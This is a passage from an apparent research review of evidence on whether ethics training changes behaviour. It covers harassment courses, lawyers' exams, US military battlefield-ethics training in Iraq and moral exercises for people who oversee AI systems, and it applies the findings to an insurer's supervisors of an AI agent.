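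The results depended on who received the training and what it covered. Training for all employees usually listed forbidden acts and their punishments. Companies that introduced it had fewer white women in management afterwards, mainly in workplaces that already had many women managers, and saw no gain for any other group. Training for managers taught them to recognise signs of trouble and intervene. After companies introduced it, the shares of white, black and Asian-American women in management rose. In workplaces with the fewest women managers, the number of white women in management grew by an estimated 16 per cent, for example from 50 to 58 among 1,000 managers.

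Dobbin and Kalev attribute the difference to the role each course gives trainees. A list of forbidden acts treats employees as suspects, while the managers' course treats managers as victims' allies. In laboratory studies they cite, the men trainers most wanted to reach reacted against lists of forbidden acts and scored higher afterwards on scales measuring willingness to harass.

The evidence for cause and effect is moderate. Companies chose when to start a programme, and a company that trained its managers to intervene may have been trying to promote women in other ways too. Dobbin and Kalev checked whether manager training worked only by signalling that the company valued equality. If so, diversity training for managers should have had the same result, and it did not. The share of women in management is also an indirect measure, because it depends on much besides harassment.

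Harassment training and ethics training both deal with right and wrong at work, and employers make both compulsory, often partly for legal protection. But harassment training touches on relations between men and women, where many trainees feel accused as members of a group. A lesson about sending medical files to a translation website doesn't single anyone out, so an equally strong backlash seems unlikely.

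The managers' course is the closer parallel to training for overseers, because an overseer's job is to watch for harm caused by others and step in. An employer can teach the same rule about confidential files by warning staff what will happen if they break it, or by showing them how to protect customers from an AI agent that is about to break it. Dobbin and Kalev's results support the second approach. They are also a reason to be cautious about buying standard compliance modules, which usually consist of forbidden acts and penalties.

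### Ethics exams for lawyers

The most familiar professional ethics exam is the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination, a two-hour test of 60 multiple-choice questions that nearly every American jurisdiction requires of lawyers. Chase College of Law's *About the Multistate Professional Responsibility Examination* explains that it measures knowledge of the standards of professional conduct, not personal values.

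Each state sets its own pass mark for the legal ethics exam, which allows a crude comparison. In a commentary for JURIST (2020), Beth Karp compared states' pass marks with complaints and sanctions per lawyer between 2014 and 2018 and found no relationship. She did not adjust for anything, including differences in how states handle complaints. Her comparison is also weak evidence about teaching, because pass marks ranged only from 75 to 86 on a scale that ends at 150, and candidates in strict and lenient states study for the same exam. It tests whether failing a few more of the weakest candidates protects the public, and any such benefit was too small to show up in her data.

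According to Karp's figures, the highest court in Illinois sanctioned 943 lawyers between 2011 and 2018. Only 14 of them were in their first five years of practice, although such lawyers made up about an eighth of the profession. New lawyers probably have less control over clients' money, and disciplinary cases take years to finish. Whatever the reason, an entrance exam would have to influence lawyers for well over five years to prevent most of these cases.

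Some evidence suggests that exam scores can identify riskier lawyers. The Daily Journal's *Study: Lower bar exam scores increase likelihood of attorney discipline* (2017) reports research by two Pepperdine University professors on the general exam for entering the profession. According to The Bar Examiner, scores on the ethics exam strongly predict scores on the multiple-choice part of the general exam, so the ethics exam may partly measure exam-taking skill. If low scorers on an ethics test for overseers later made worse decisions, their employer could not assume that a lack of ethics was the cause or that more ethics teaching would help.

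### Compulsory hours for lawyers

Most American states also require lawyers to keep taking courses, typically for 12 to 15 hours a year. The courses cover law in general, with ethics as one subject among many. Attendance is usually enough to meet the requirement. *Is MCLE a Good Thing?*, by Ziegler and Kuhn, quotes the president of Michigan's bar association, who observed that no state made its lawyers pass a test at the end.

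Ziegler and Kuhn compared lawyers' disciplinary figures from the three years before and the three years after five states introduced compulsory hours. The number of full investigations per lawyer fell in all five. Complaints fell in two of the four states that published them, and public sanctions fell in three of the five. In Alaska, sanctions more than doubled, from 0.34 to 0.80 per cent of lawyers a year.

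They concluded that compulsory education was a good thing, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. Only the fall in investigations was statistically significant, and only because they used a one-sided test, which checks for improvement but not harm. A standard two-sided test of the same five states would not have reached significance. They also had no comparison states. In Illinois, investigations had already dropped from 7.13 to 6.45 per 100 lawyers in the three years before the requirement, and they fell more slowly after it.

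A newer study by the economist and lawyer Kyle Rozema, reported in TaxProf Blog's *How Do Continuing Education Requirements Affect A Workforce?* (2025), is more useful because it shows which lawyers leave. Compulsory education reduced the number of licensed lawyers in a state by about 5 per cent, mostly people who did not practise there full-time. Rozema found no evidence that it reduced client complaints. Deadlines for completing the hours had a modest short-term effect on misconduct and pushed higher-risk lawyers out of the profession at higher rates than others.

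The last of these findings is an effect of screening, which could easily be mistaken for an effect of teaching. Suppose a state has 1,000 lawyers. Fifty are high-risk, with a 10 per cent chance of misconduct each year, and the other 950 have a 1 per cent chance. On average, 14.5 lawyers offend each year, a rate of 1.45 per cent. A new requirement then leads 50 lawyers to give up their licences, 20 of them high-risk. Of the 950 who stay, about 12.2 offend each year, a rate of 1.28 per cent. Misconduct per lawyer has fallen by 11 per cent even though no lawyer's behaviour has changed.

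Clients may still be safer, so screening is a benefit. But an employer gets that benefit only if the requirement removes people, and the insurer's 60 supervisors will probably all take the course and keep their jobs. Screening may also have a drawback, since Rozema found suggestive evidence that the requirements left relatively fewer lawyers for people who already had few options for legal help.

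Many American states also require accountants to take ethics courses or exams. Accountants' clients can see and complain about different things than lawyers' clients can, so lawyers' disciplinary records are only a rough guide to whether these requirements improve accountants' conduct.

### If overseers had a licence to lose

Some of the good conduct in licensed professions must come from the penalties attached to the licence. An adviser who steals from a client risks losing their career. A certificate in AI governance that nobody can revoke carries no such penalty, and copying a licensed profession's syllabus would not add one.

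A government could license overseers and revoke the licence after serious failures. The effect would depend on which failures count. Regulators of advisers and lawyers mostly act on complaints about harm, which for overseers would mean wrongful approvals. A customer whose medical files leak will complain, but one whose claim takes two days longer because an overseer refused a harmless request will hardly ever learn the reason. An overseer who could lose his licence for wrongful approvals but not for wrongful refusals would sensibly refuse anything doubtful. He would become stricter without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the backlog would grow.

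He would also have a reason to keep quiet about his errors. If he realises in the evening that he approved batch 14 by mistake, the insurer needs to know while it can still ask the translation website to delete the files. A licensing body that wanted such reports would have to treat a mistake he promptly admits more leniently than one an auditor finds later. It would also have to count both unjustified refusals and unjustified approvals when it reviewed his record.

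## Law-of-war and battlefield ethics training in armed forces

Armed forces already have much of what a licensing body for overseers would need: compulsory training, written rules, and courts that can punish people who break them. Their members also make quick decisions, often with poor information, that can harm people who have no say in them. Battlefield ethics training overlaps with law-of-war training but also covers choices the law leaves open, and the anger, fear and loyalty that can lead soldiers to break rules they know well.

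### What soldiers in Iraq admitted to

In 2006 the US Army's survey of the mental health of its troops in Iraq included questions about ethics for the first time. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011) report the answers of 1,320 soldiers in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*. About 13 per cent said they had unnecessarily damaged or destroyed private property, and 6 per cent said they had unnecessarily hit or kicked a non-combatant. Only 36 per cent agreed that they would report a member of their unit for mistreating a non-combatant, and 44 per cent agreed that they would do so for injuring or killing an innocent one.

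JURIST's *Pentagon troop survey finds abusing Iraqi non-combatants broadly accepted* (2007) reports that 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of Marines in the survey agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect. More than a third of the troops would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Stress also seemed to matter. Soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely as others to have hit or kicked a non-combatant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

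The armed forces responded with more training. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008) records that the Marine Corps increased the time recruits spent on its values from 14 to 41.5 hours and published pocket-sized discussion guides on law-of-war cases. The Army added more battlefield ethics to its courses for junior leaders, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The Department of Defense called its ethics training the finest in the world but conceded that no training could completely prevent violations. It reported no evidence that the extra hours had changed anyone's conduct.

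The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) V* (2008) compares a second survey, from autumn 2007, with the first, after adjusting for rank, sex and months in Iraq. The share of soldiers who called their ethics training adequate rose slightly, from 76.8 per cent in 2006 to 79.9 per cent. The misconduct they reported hardly changed. The only clear improvement was that fewer said members of their unit "modified" the rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force (7.4 per cent, down from 10.0). The share who would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant fell from 45.5 to 41.2 per cent. This did not surprise the Army's researchers, because morale within units had risen and reporting a comrade goes against the bonds soldiers form on deployment.

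The 2007 survey is a poor test of the new courses because its average respondent had been in Iraq for more than nine months, and so had left home at about the time commanders received the 2006 results. But it does show that an employer can learn little by asking staff whether their training was adequate. Soldiers' opinion of their training improved in a year when their conduct mostly did not and they became less willing to report a killing.

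### A lesson with film clips

The general in charge of the multinational division in central Iraq then ordered ethics training for everyone under his command. A psychiatrist led the design team, which included a lawyer, a doctor and a chaplain. Soldiers had told the Army's researchers that slide presentations did not work and that they wanted to hear from their own leaders and from people who had deployed before.

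The resulting lesson took 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed short clips from war films and used a script to start a discussion about each. One clip, from *Platoon*, shows soldiers searching a village just after a firefight. The group discussed how to cope with stress and recognise warning signs, such as a comrade who curses at villagers or breaks things for no reason. Leaders used a clip from *Black Hawk Down* to raise the problem of deciding whether a child is a fighter. After a scene in which a civilian dies in confused street fighting, they explained that an investigation can also reassure soldiers that they acted properly.

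Senior officers taught the leaders directly below them, who taught the next level down, until all soldiers had taken part in a small group with the people they fought alongside. A script kept the lesson consistent, but leaders could relate it to their own unit's problems.

Warner and colleagues evaluated the lesson in one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. As a baseline, they used the answers of 397 brigade members who had taken part in the Army's 2007 survey. Three to four months after the lesson, they asked another 500 randomly chosen soldiers the same questions in an anonymous survey, and 421 replied. The table compares the brigade with the two surveys across Iraq. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce at least as large a difference between the brigade's two surveys.

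| What soldiers reported | All Iraq, 2006 | All Iraq, 2007 | Brigade before | Brigade after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% | 0.004 |
| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% | <0.0001 |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 0.093 |
| Unit "modified" the rules of engagement | 11% | 8% | 6.6% | 4.5% | 0.261 |
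| Unit "ignored" the rules of engagement | 6% | 5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 0.724 |
| Would report mistreatment of a non-combatant | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% | <0.0001 |
| Would report injuring or killing an innocent one | 44% | 41% | 41.6% | 64.4% | <0.0001 |

These are large changes for a lesson of at most an hour and a half. On a standard conversion, the fall in property damage corresponds to a d of about 0.6, and the rise in willingness to report mistreatment to a d of about 0.5. University ethics courses produce gains of roughly that size on written tests. The share of soldiers who had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond also fell, from 30.0 to 11.2 per cent.

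The three changes that were not statistically significant are only weak evidence that the training failed. Hitting and kicking fell by nearly half, but so few soldiers admitted to it that surveys of this size had only about an even chance of detecting such a fall. Few units ignored the rules of engagement to begin with, so that figure had little room to improve.

For someone supervising an AI agent, the most relevant answers are about intervention. The share of soldiers who had stopped a comrade from mistreating a non-combatant fell from 5.0 to 2.9 per cent, but mistreatment had also become rarer, so the fall doesn't show that the lesson failed. Before the lesson, 34 soldiers had witnessed mistreatment and 20 had stopped a comrade, while afterwards 12 had witnessed it and 12 had intervened. These numbers are very small, and the witnesses and the interveners may not have been the same people.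 Still, an insurer that counted only refusals could misread its logs in the same way, because good supervisors would refuse fewer requests if its AI agent began to make fewer harmful ones.

### Other explanations for the improvement

Every brigade in the division received the lesson, and the evaluation has no untrained brigade from the same months for comparison. The surveys were anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individuals. Instead, they compared two random samples, which were similar in age, sex, rank and previous deployments.

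Differences in who answered are unlikely to explain the result. Seventy-nine of the 500 soldiers chosen for the second survey did not take part. The rate of property damage among all 500 would have stayed at 13.6 per cent only if 47 of those 79 had damaged property unnecessarily, and hardly any group of soldiers in Iraq behaved that badly.

A lull in the fighting is a more serious possibility, because combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct in the brigade. Each additional point on a scale of combat experiences was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds of damaging property or hitting someone, so ten more points meant roughly double the odds. Warner and colleagues reply that combat exposure had not fallen. More soldiers in the second survey than in the first had fired their weapons (26 per cent, against 19) and seen dead Americans (37 per cent, against 29), which should have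 made conduct worse.

However, soldiers reported their combat experiences for the whole deployment, and by the second survey they had been in Iraq for several more months. Yet the share who had ever come under attack was almost the same, at 50 per cent in the first survey and 51 per cent in the second. Perhaps those who regularly left the base had all come under attack early on, and the rest never did. Or perhaps the later months were quieter, which a cumulative measure would not show. The war as a whole was becoming less intense. The U.S. Army's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) VI* (2009) found less combat exposure by early 2009 than in any earlier survey year except 2004.

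Soldiers might also behave better as they gain experience. Warner and colleagues cite contrary evidence from an analysis of the 2007 survey, in which soldiers who had spent longer in Iraq reported more misconduct and were less willing to report others. But according to the U.S. Army report on that survey, misconduct was higher among soldiers further into their deployment only until about the ninth or tenth month. It was lower after that, and combat did not explain the decline. The brigade's second survey covered roughly the eighth to the twelfth month, which includes the peak and part of the decline. The 2007 data also come from different units at different stages, so they cannot show how one brigade would have changed without training.

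A smaller problem is that the two surveys may have covered periods of different lengths. The first asked about everything since the start of the deployment, and the second asked about the previous three months. Warner and colleagues treat the two periods as equal because they date the first survey to August, three to four months into the deployment. The Army's report dates it to September and October, when the brigade could have been in Iraq for up to five months. If 13.6 per cent of soldiers damaged property over five months, and each soldier's risk was the same every month, about 8.4 per cent would have done so over three. A fall from 8.4 to 5.0 per cent would be on the edge of statistical significance. The correction is probably smaller, since some soldiers damage property repeatedly, and it would not affect the answers about reporting comrades, which do not refer to any period.

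The soldiers may also not have answered honestly, because their own leaders had recently told them which answers were right. Warner and colleagues point out that the questionnaires were anonymous and placed in a locked box, and that several months had passed since the lesson. These conditions reduce the fear of punishment, but soldiers could still want to describe themselves as behaving the way their leaders had asked. The wording allowed this because each soldier decided which damage had been "necessary". As in the survey of American scientists, training may also have increased reports of misconduct by leading people to recognise more of their conduct as wrong.

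Some of the improvement is probably real. The gain in willingness to report is the hardest to attribute to a quieter war or a longer period, and across Iraq that willingness had been flat or falling. But soldiers may not have acted on it. The two-day course for Ghanaian traffic police had no robust effect on whether officers reported their colleagues.

### The lesson and the commander's message

Even if the training caused the whole improvement, it may have worked for reasons other than its ethical content. A soldier who sat through the lesson also learned that the general had ordered it, and that his sergeant took it seriously and now expected him to report abuse. A two-minute order with the same message might have achieved much of this. Warner and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation. They doubt that the choice of film clips mattered much and credit the discussions with leaders,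 which they think changed the units' culture.

An employer with enough staff could separate the effect of the discussion's content from the effect of having a manager lead it. Some teams would have the discussion with their own manager, and others would have the same discussion with an outside trainer. A third group of teams would only hear their manager say that refusing a doubtful request is part of the job, and a fourth would get nothing. The employer could save everyone an hour if the manager's statement worked as well as the full discussion. If the outside trainer did as well as the manager, the effect would be due to the content.

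In the Iraq programme, people's own superiors taught the ethics training and answered questions about it. Ethics courses for staff usually leave this out, but an employer who wants to copy the programme should include it. Otherwise, staff may pay more attention to what their manager says about the work queue than to the training.

The soldiers' opinions of the lesson are harder to interpret. Between half and two-thirds agreed with each of nine statements about it, including the criticism that it gave the impression that all soldiers commit ethical violations. Either many soldiers valued the lesson and also felt accused by it, or some gave the same answer to every statement.

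### Knowing the law, accepting it and obeying it

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war among armed forces worldwide, has long worried that teaching the law may not be enough. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004) reported the organization's first large study of the question. The study drew on an earlier survey of some 15,000 civilians and fighters in 15 war zones, questionnaires from about a hundred fighters or former fighters in each of Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia, and older research into obedience and group pressure.

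Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard found that people in very different cultures accept general principles, such as the rule against attacking civilians. Agreement weakens when they are asked about a dilemma, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who are helping the enemy. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard conclude that knowing a rule does not make a fighter favour it, and that even a fighter who sincerely favours it may not follow it in combat.

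Fighters may break a rule they accept because their group expects it, because they feel that their superiors are responsible, or because they have persuaded themselves that the enemy deserves it. According to Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, violations occur more often when nobody has specifically forbidden them, or when leaders imply that they will overlook them, than when superiors order them.

The insurer's supervisor could likewise know that medical files must stay inside the company, agree with the rule and still approve batch 14, because everyone on his team approves such requests and his manager has never objected. Another course would do little to change that. His manager has to say clearly that such transfers are forbidden and act accordingly.

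Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard made a similar recommendation to the Red Cross. They called the idea that a fighter is morally autonomous "mistaken", and advised teaching the law as binding norms instead of appealing to the values behind it. They said armed forces would also need proper training, strict orders and effective punishment. They told the Red Cross to decide whether it was trying to impart knowledge, change attitudes or influence behaviour. The same advice would improve most ethics courses for overseers.

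The evidence for this programme is too weak to justify such confident recommendations. The fighters reported their views and intentions, but nobody observed them in combat. The study also did not compare forces with strict orders and punishments to forces without them, so the case for relying on orders rather than values rests mainly on general research into obedience.

The Red Cross partly changed its mind in a second study, *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018). It still considered formal rules and training necessary, but concluded that they were not sufficient because informal norms within small units and the example set by junior leaders also shape what soldiers do. The researchers looked for sources of restraint beyond legal training and examined violence that could have happened but did not, as one of them describes in *What Are the Roots of Restraint?* (Political Violence at a Glance).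 One of the main findings, according to Trew (2025) in *This is who we are*, was that soldiers have many motives for complying with the same law. Some hold back because the law requires it, and others because they believe abusing prisoners is beneath a professional soldier or contrary to their religion.

The two studies need not conflict in practice. Obedience and professional pride lead to the same decision when there is a firm rule to follow. When no rule applies, or a manager hints that the rule is negotiable, pride in doing the job properly may be a more reliable motive than obedience, though neither study tested this directly.

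### Officer trainees and the units they later led

*Can IHL training influence military conduct in war* (Bell, 2024) summarises the best-known attempt to measure the effect of longer training, which used surveys of 1,126 people training to become US Army officers. IHL stands for international humanitarian law, another name for the law of war. Some of those surveyed were cadets at West Point, the Army's four-year academy, while others trained part-time at a civilian university or attended a three-month officer school. All three programmes teach the same norms, but West Point devotes far more hours to them.

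Bell asked trainees to weigh three goals that can conflict in war: military advantage, their own unit's safety, and the protection of civilians. When asked at the start of training whether they would risk their unit's safety to limit civilian deaths, trainees in all three programmes were ambivalent or put their unit first. By the end, West Point cadets put civilians first, while trainees in the shorter programmes had changed slightly or not at all. The shorter programmes did make trainees more protective of civilians when the competing goal was military advantage.

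Bell also surveyed students at civilian universities, whose views did not change between the start and end of their studies, so growing older at university does not explain the shift. But he surveyed different trainees at the start and end of a programme, and cadets who disliked West Point's values may have left before the end.

It is also unclear which part of West Point changed the cadets. Bell uses "IHL training" for everything they learn about the law of war, military ethics and military law over four years. The additional law lessons did not appear to explain the shift. Graduates Bell interviewed stressed ethics simulations, discussions and time with combat veterans. No employer will send its agent supervisors to a residential academy for four years. Even the shortest programme in the study lasted three months, and it had little effect on the hardest question.

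This does not fit well with the large improvement after 90 minutes of training in Iraq. The results may differ because the sacrifices involved were different. A soldier who stops smashing furniture during a house search loses nothing by it, whereas Bell's trainees had to say that they would put their friends in danger. A short lesson may be enough to stop people from doing needless harm but too little to make them accept a serious sacrifice. Most of what the insurer wants from its supervisor requires little sacrifice, since refusing batch 14 takes him only a few minutes. The head of recruitment may have to tell her employer that the software it has been waiting for is unfair, and a short course is less likely to get her to do that.

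To find out whether training affected conduct, Bell asked Army veterans about the officers who had led them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Veterans said that leaders from West Point enforced the law of war more often than other leaders did, but that the two groups were equally strict about other rules. This suggests that the difference wasn't simply due to West Point producing stricter officers. Veterans also said West Point leaders put more emphasis on values and on protecting civilians, but neither difference was statistically significant.

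The strongest relationship in Bell's data is between leaders' messages and units' priorities. Veterans were much more likely to say their unit had made protecting civilians a priority if its leaders had stressed that doing so was right or was part of being an American soldier. This held after Bell controlled for discipline, morale, enemy threat and time under fire. However, the same veteran answered both questions, years after the event and in similar words, and someone who remembers his unit fondly may rate both it and its leader highly. The result supports training managers as well as the people they supervise, but it does not show how much civilians benefited.

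The Marine Corps responded to the 2006 survey in part by strengthening the ethical side of its martial arts programme, in which instructors combine hand-to-hand fighting with discussions of values. Siedlik and colleagues surveyed 55 new Marines three times over six weeks of training that included this programme. But over that period, the Marines became more likely to say that they would act unethically and more tolerant of unethical acts by others. The sample is small, and other parts of recruit training may have caused the change, but the discussions evidently did not prevent it.

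### Decisions under exhaustion

None of the research described so far put soldiers in a situation and watched what they did. A Norwegian experiment published in 2001 came much closer. Researchers denied 44 officer cadets sleep during the first five days of a combat course, then ordered them to attack a small, dimly lit camp. The cadets expected to shoot at lifelike dummies, but the targets were living people, and the instructors had secretly disabled the cadets' weapons. The people in the camp kept still while the team leaders looked it over, then began to move visibly once the teams were in position.

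Twenty-six of the 44 cadets pulled the trigger. Fifteen said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual, and the other 11 had noticed something, such as people moving, but tried to fire anyway. Eighteen cadets held their fire, 16 of them after seeing that the figures were alive, and possibly for that reason. Only one of those 16 tried to warn the others.

The results can be divided in the same way as the agent supervisor's decisions. Of the 44 cadets, 27 (61 per cent) noticed that something was wrong. Of those 27, 16 (59 per cent) held their fire, and one of those 16 (6 per cent) tried to stop his or her teammates. All the cadets had at least two years of military training and service, and presumably none of them needed a lesson to know that they must not shoot unsuspecting people on a training ground. They had trouble noticing the problem, and then acting on it while their team was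 carrying out an order.

The experiment had no rested group, so it cannot show how much of this was due to lack of sleep. Office work is also much less stressful than a combat course. But the last figure should concern any employer that relies on two people to check the same decision, because the second person may see the problem, quietly decline to take part, and leave the first to go ahead.

In a later Norwegian study, from 2010, 92 cadets took a test much like the Defining Issues Test, once when rested and once when short of sleep. Many who had relied on broad principles when rested relied more on rules and accepted norms when tired, but they did not become significantly more self-interested. The researchers concluded that clear rules of engagement are valuable because exhausted people can still use them. For an overseer near the end of a shift, a short list of approved translation websites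 may be more useful than the ability to reason well about confidentiality.

Courses that teach ethical reasoning can still improve it, at least in a classroom. Swiss researchers gave 46 officers five days of practice, six hours a day, in working through dilemmas from real missions, alone and then in groups. Their written analyses improved, and 20 officers retested six months later still did better than before the course, though not as well as at its end. The officers were already experienced at solving military problems, but before the course they had no structured way to approach moral ones. Such a method would probably help a deployment approver more than an agent supervisor, who has far less time for each decision.

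### Reporting a comrade and stopping one

Loyalty is the obstacle that military researchers mention most often, and it affects some actions more than others. Therrien and Messervey analysed 2,512 responses from Canadian troops deployed to Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010, using questions modelled on the American ones. Depending on the task force, 73 to 92 per cent said they might or would report a comrade to stop the mistreatment of non-combatants, and 85 to 97 per cent said they might or would step in themselves. Soldiers were consistently more willing to intervene than to report. The Canadian figures are higher than the American ones partly because the Canadian survey let people answer "might".

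Loyalty is less of a problem for people who supervise AI agents, because they betray nobody when they refuse a request from software. It becomes a problem only when they see a colleague approving everything without looking. Training that borrows from the armed forces should therefore spend less time on the courage to refuse the machine and more on what to do about a careless colleague. Teaching staff to speak to the colleague before going to a manager would fit what the Canadian soldiers said they were willing to do.

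Thompson and Jetly (2014), in *Battlefield ethics training*, propose building ethical problems into demanding field exercises, so that soldiers face them while tired, busy and trying to complete a mission. They argue for this approach but report no results. A more recent review, *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations*, says that the effect of scenario-based training on ethical decisions "remains under-researched" and cites the evaluation in Iraq as a notable exception. It also describes a Canadian course for United Nations military observers, in which reservists acted out a militia's abuse of civilians during a day-long exercise. Researchers could record trainees' actions as events unfolded and change parts of the scenario to see what made a difference.

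Exercises of this kind would also suit officers who approve targets that an AI system proposes. The soldiers and cadets in the studies above mostly saw the people they might harm, or could have looked. An officer at a screen may see only a marker, a label and a confidence score, and knowing the law protects civilians will not help if nothing on the screen shows that any are present. An exercise could mix lawful, urgent targets with targets that have civilians nearby, whom officers would see only if they opened the video. Researchers could randomly assign officers to a law-of-war refresher, practice with the system, or both, and count how many targets of each kind they approved.

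## Ethics instruction for people who build or oversee AI

Most evaluations of ethics teaching in computing record what people think of a course, how they rate their own awareness, or what they say they would do in a written case. Few test decisions as realistic as those in military field exercises.

### Moral exercises for overseers

The most direct attempt to teach ethics to overseers is probably a set of "moral exercises" developed at Italian universities. *Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi, 2023) describes three of these structured discussions. In the first, colleagues agree on the values they share. In the second, they decide a single case and ask whether they would accept their decision as a general rule. In the third, they discuss whether to make an exception in a case where following the rule might do harm.

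The insurer's supervisors, for instance, might agree that confidentiality matters more than speed and adopt a rule against sending customers' files outside the company. They would then have to consider a hospital that needs a patient's file within the hour.

The exercises do not guarantee good rules. Scantamburlo, Crafa and Grandi imagine doctors who have received a bad diagnosis from an AI tool. The doctors start with the rule "tell the truth" and end up deciding to disclose the AI's role only if they fully agree with its assessment. But a patient may most want to know about the AI when the doctor disagrees with it. The researchers care more about engaging people in a shared process than about the answer, so they accept that groups can reach different rules from the same facts.

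They also say that the exercises train moral dispositions rather than technical skills and cannot make up for people's limited ability to assess an algorithm's output. So even a successful exercise would mostly affect how the insurer's supervisor judges a transfer he has already noticed and how much he cares about stopping it.

### A session in Milan and two shorter ones

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, report three pilots from 2024. The fullest took four hours and involved 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, including project managers and programmers. They discussed a virtual assistant that the company was building to answer staff questions from internal documents, and that 11 managers were already trying out. The session went as follows:

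1. The moderators explained the aims and described the assistant. The task was to identify risks and recommend ways to reduce them.
2. Each participant privately wrote down the values at stake and the possible risks, then chose the most serious risk. They chose a recommendation in the same way. Small boxes on the worksheet kept the answers short.
3. Participants sat in a circle and read their notes aloud without explaining them. The others did not comment, but wrote down what they heard as faithfully as they could.
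4. Each participant read out one recommendation from somebody else that seemed especially relevant. Everyone then submitted two recommendations to a shared online list, their own and the one they had picked.
5. Participants reread their notes and formed small groups. Each group reported the two recommendations with the most agreement and wrote one more, which could combine similar ideas or preserve an unusual one. The moderators counted the overlaps between the groups' lists to produce a ranking.

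The employees worried that the assistant would draw on conflicting versions of the same document, and that colleagues would talk to each other less. One wrote that people would not ask questions freely if they thought someone was monitoring them. The employees strongly agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the tool's quality. The company used a report of the results in its later work on the assistant.

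The other pilots involved 20 people at an AI ethics workshop in Germany and 15 students on a German university course about trustworthy AI. Both groups discussed an AI tutor for university students in 90-minute sessions that left out the final group stage.

The workshop participants already knew the field and tended to write stock phrases such as "human in the loop", while the Milan employees wrote about their own documents and colleagues. Crafa and Scantamburlo suspect the AI tutor was too theoretical for the workshop participants, since it had no bearing on their work. The groups differed in other ways too, but an employer would do well to build its exercises around a system its staff use.

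### Why the pilots cannot show better decisions

In an anonymous questionnaire, the Milan employees gave the session an average of 4.8 out of 5 for comfort and 4.2 for how much it stimulated ethical reflection. All of them gave the top score to the statement that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession.

These scores show that people liked the exercise and thought it worthwhile. American soldiers in Iraq also came to think more highly of their ethics training during a year when their conduct barely changed. The pilot sessions had no comparison group and no test beforehand, and the same two researchers moderated them and analysed the worksheets. The employees might have identified as many risks in an ordinary four-hour meeting about the assistant.

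Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the exercises' effect on participants is hard to measure, and they would like to give overseers a way to track their progress. They also conclude that the exercises can strengthen people's ability to identify key issues, but the pilots did not test this.

Some participants asked what made their recommendations morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo reply that moral decisions can hardly be sorted into correct and incorrect, though one can say what makes a decision process good. This is reasonable for a question such as how far an assistant should be allowed to replace conversations between colleagues, but less convincing for batch 14, where whether the attachment contains medical files is a question of fact.

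Researchers could test the exercises by planting faults in an assistant, such as an obsolete leave policy and a salary file that everyone can open, and having two groups of staff try it. Beforehand, one group would do a moral exercise and the other would hold an ordinary meeting. The researchers would count how many faults each group found and how many harmless features it objected to.

They should also check what happens to unusual concerns. One student said they would have put sustainability first when working alone, but the group concentrated on shared concerns such as privacy. If only one member of the head of recruitment's team had noticed the table on career gaps, ranking concerns by popularity could put that one at the bottom of the list. The final group stage, which the students skipped, is meant to prevent this.

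### Giving software developers a code of ethics

An employer could also just give people a code of ethics and tell them to use it. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

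Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, showed them a short version of the code and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then decided what to do in 11 cases, most of them adapted from questions developers had posted online.

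The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers in any case, among either students or professionals. One case resembled the scandal in which Volkswagen's software hid the emissions of its diesel cars from inspectors. In that case, by the published counts, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43 per cent) would have built software to evade a test, as would 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38 per cent). The students were less willing, at 5 of the 29 who saw the code and 7 of the 34 who did not.

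This null result is weaker than it looks. Where professionals without the code split evenly on a case, the experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to about 24 per cent among those with the code, but it would usually have missed a smaller one. The comparison group also received an ethical message, so the experiment tested only what the code added to that message. The researchers also preferred cases that had divided people in a pilot, so a change in the answers would not always have been an improvement.

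Reading a code also involves much less instruction than taking a course. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies from other fields in which people made fewer unethical choices in simulated decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect. Their own experiment is evidence that a document staff read once is unlikely to have much effect.

Knowing about a relevant scandal may have helped more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards would have built the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers did not assign anyone to learn about the scandal, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways. The task was also almost identical to the case these students had read about. A story about leaked medical files might help the insurer's supervisor with batch 14, but not with a request that looks quite different.

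### Ethics courses for computing students

Many universities now put short ethics sessions into technical courses, an approach called embedded ethics. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of such sessions. First-year students reported more interest in ethics and more confidence in handling ethical issues after one session. Further sessions in the same term did not raise their confidence. The scores dropped between terms, and later sessions only brought them back to their earlier level.

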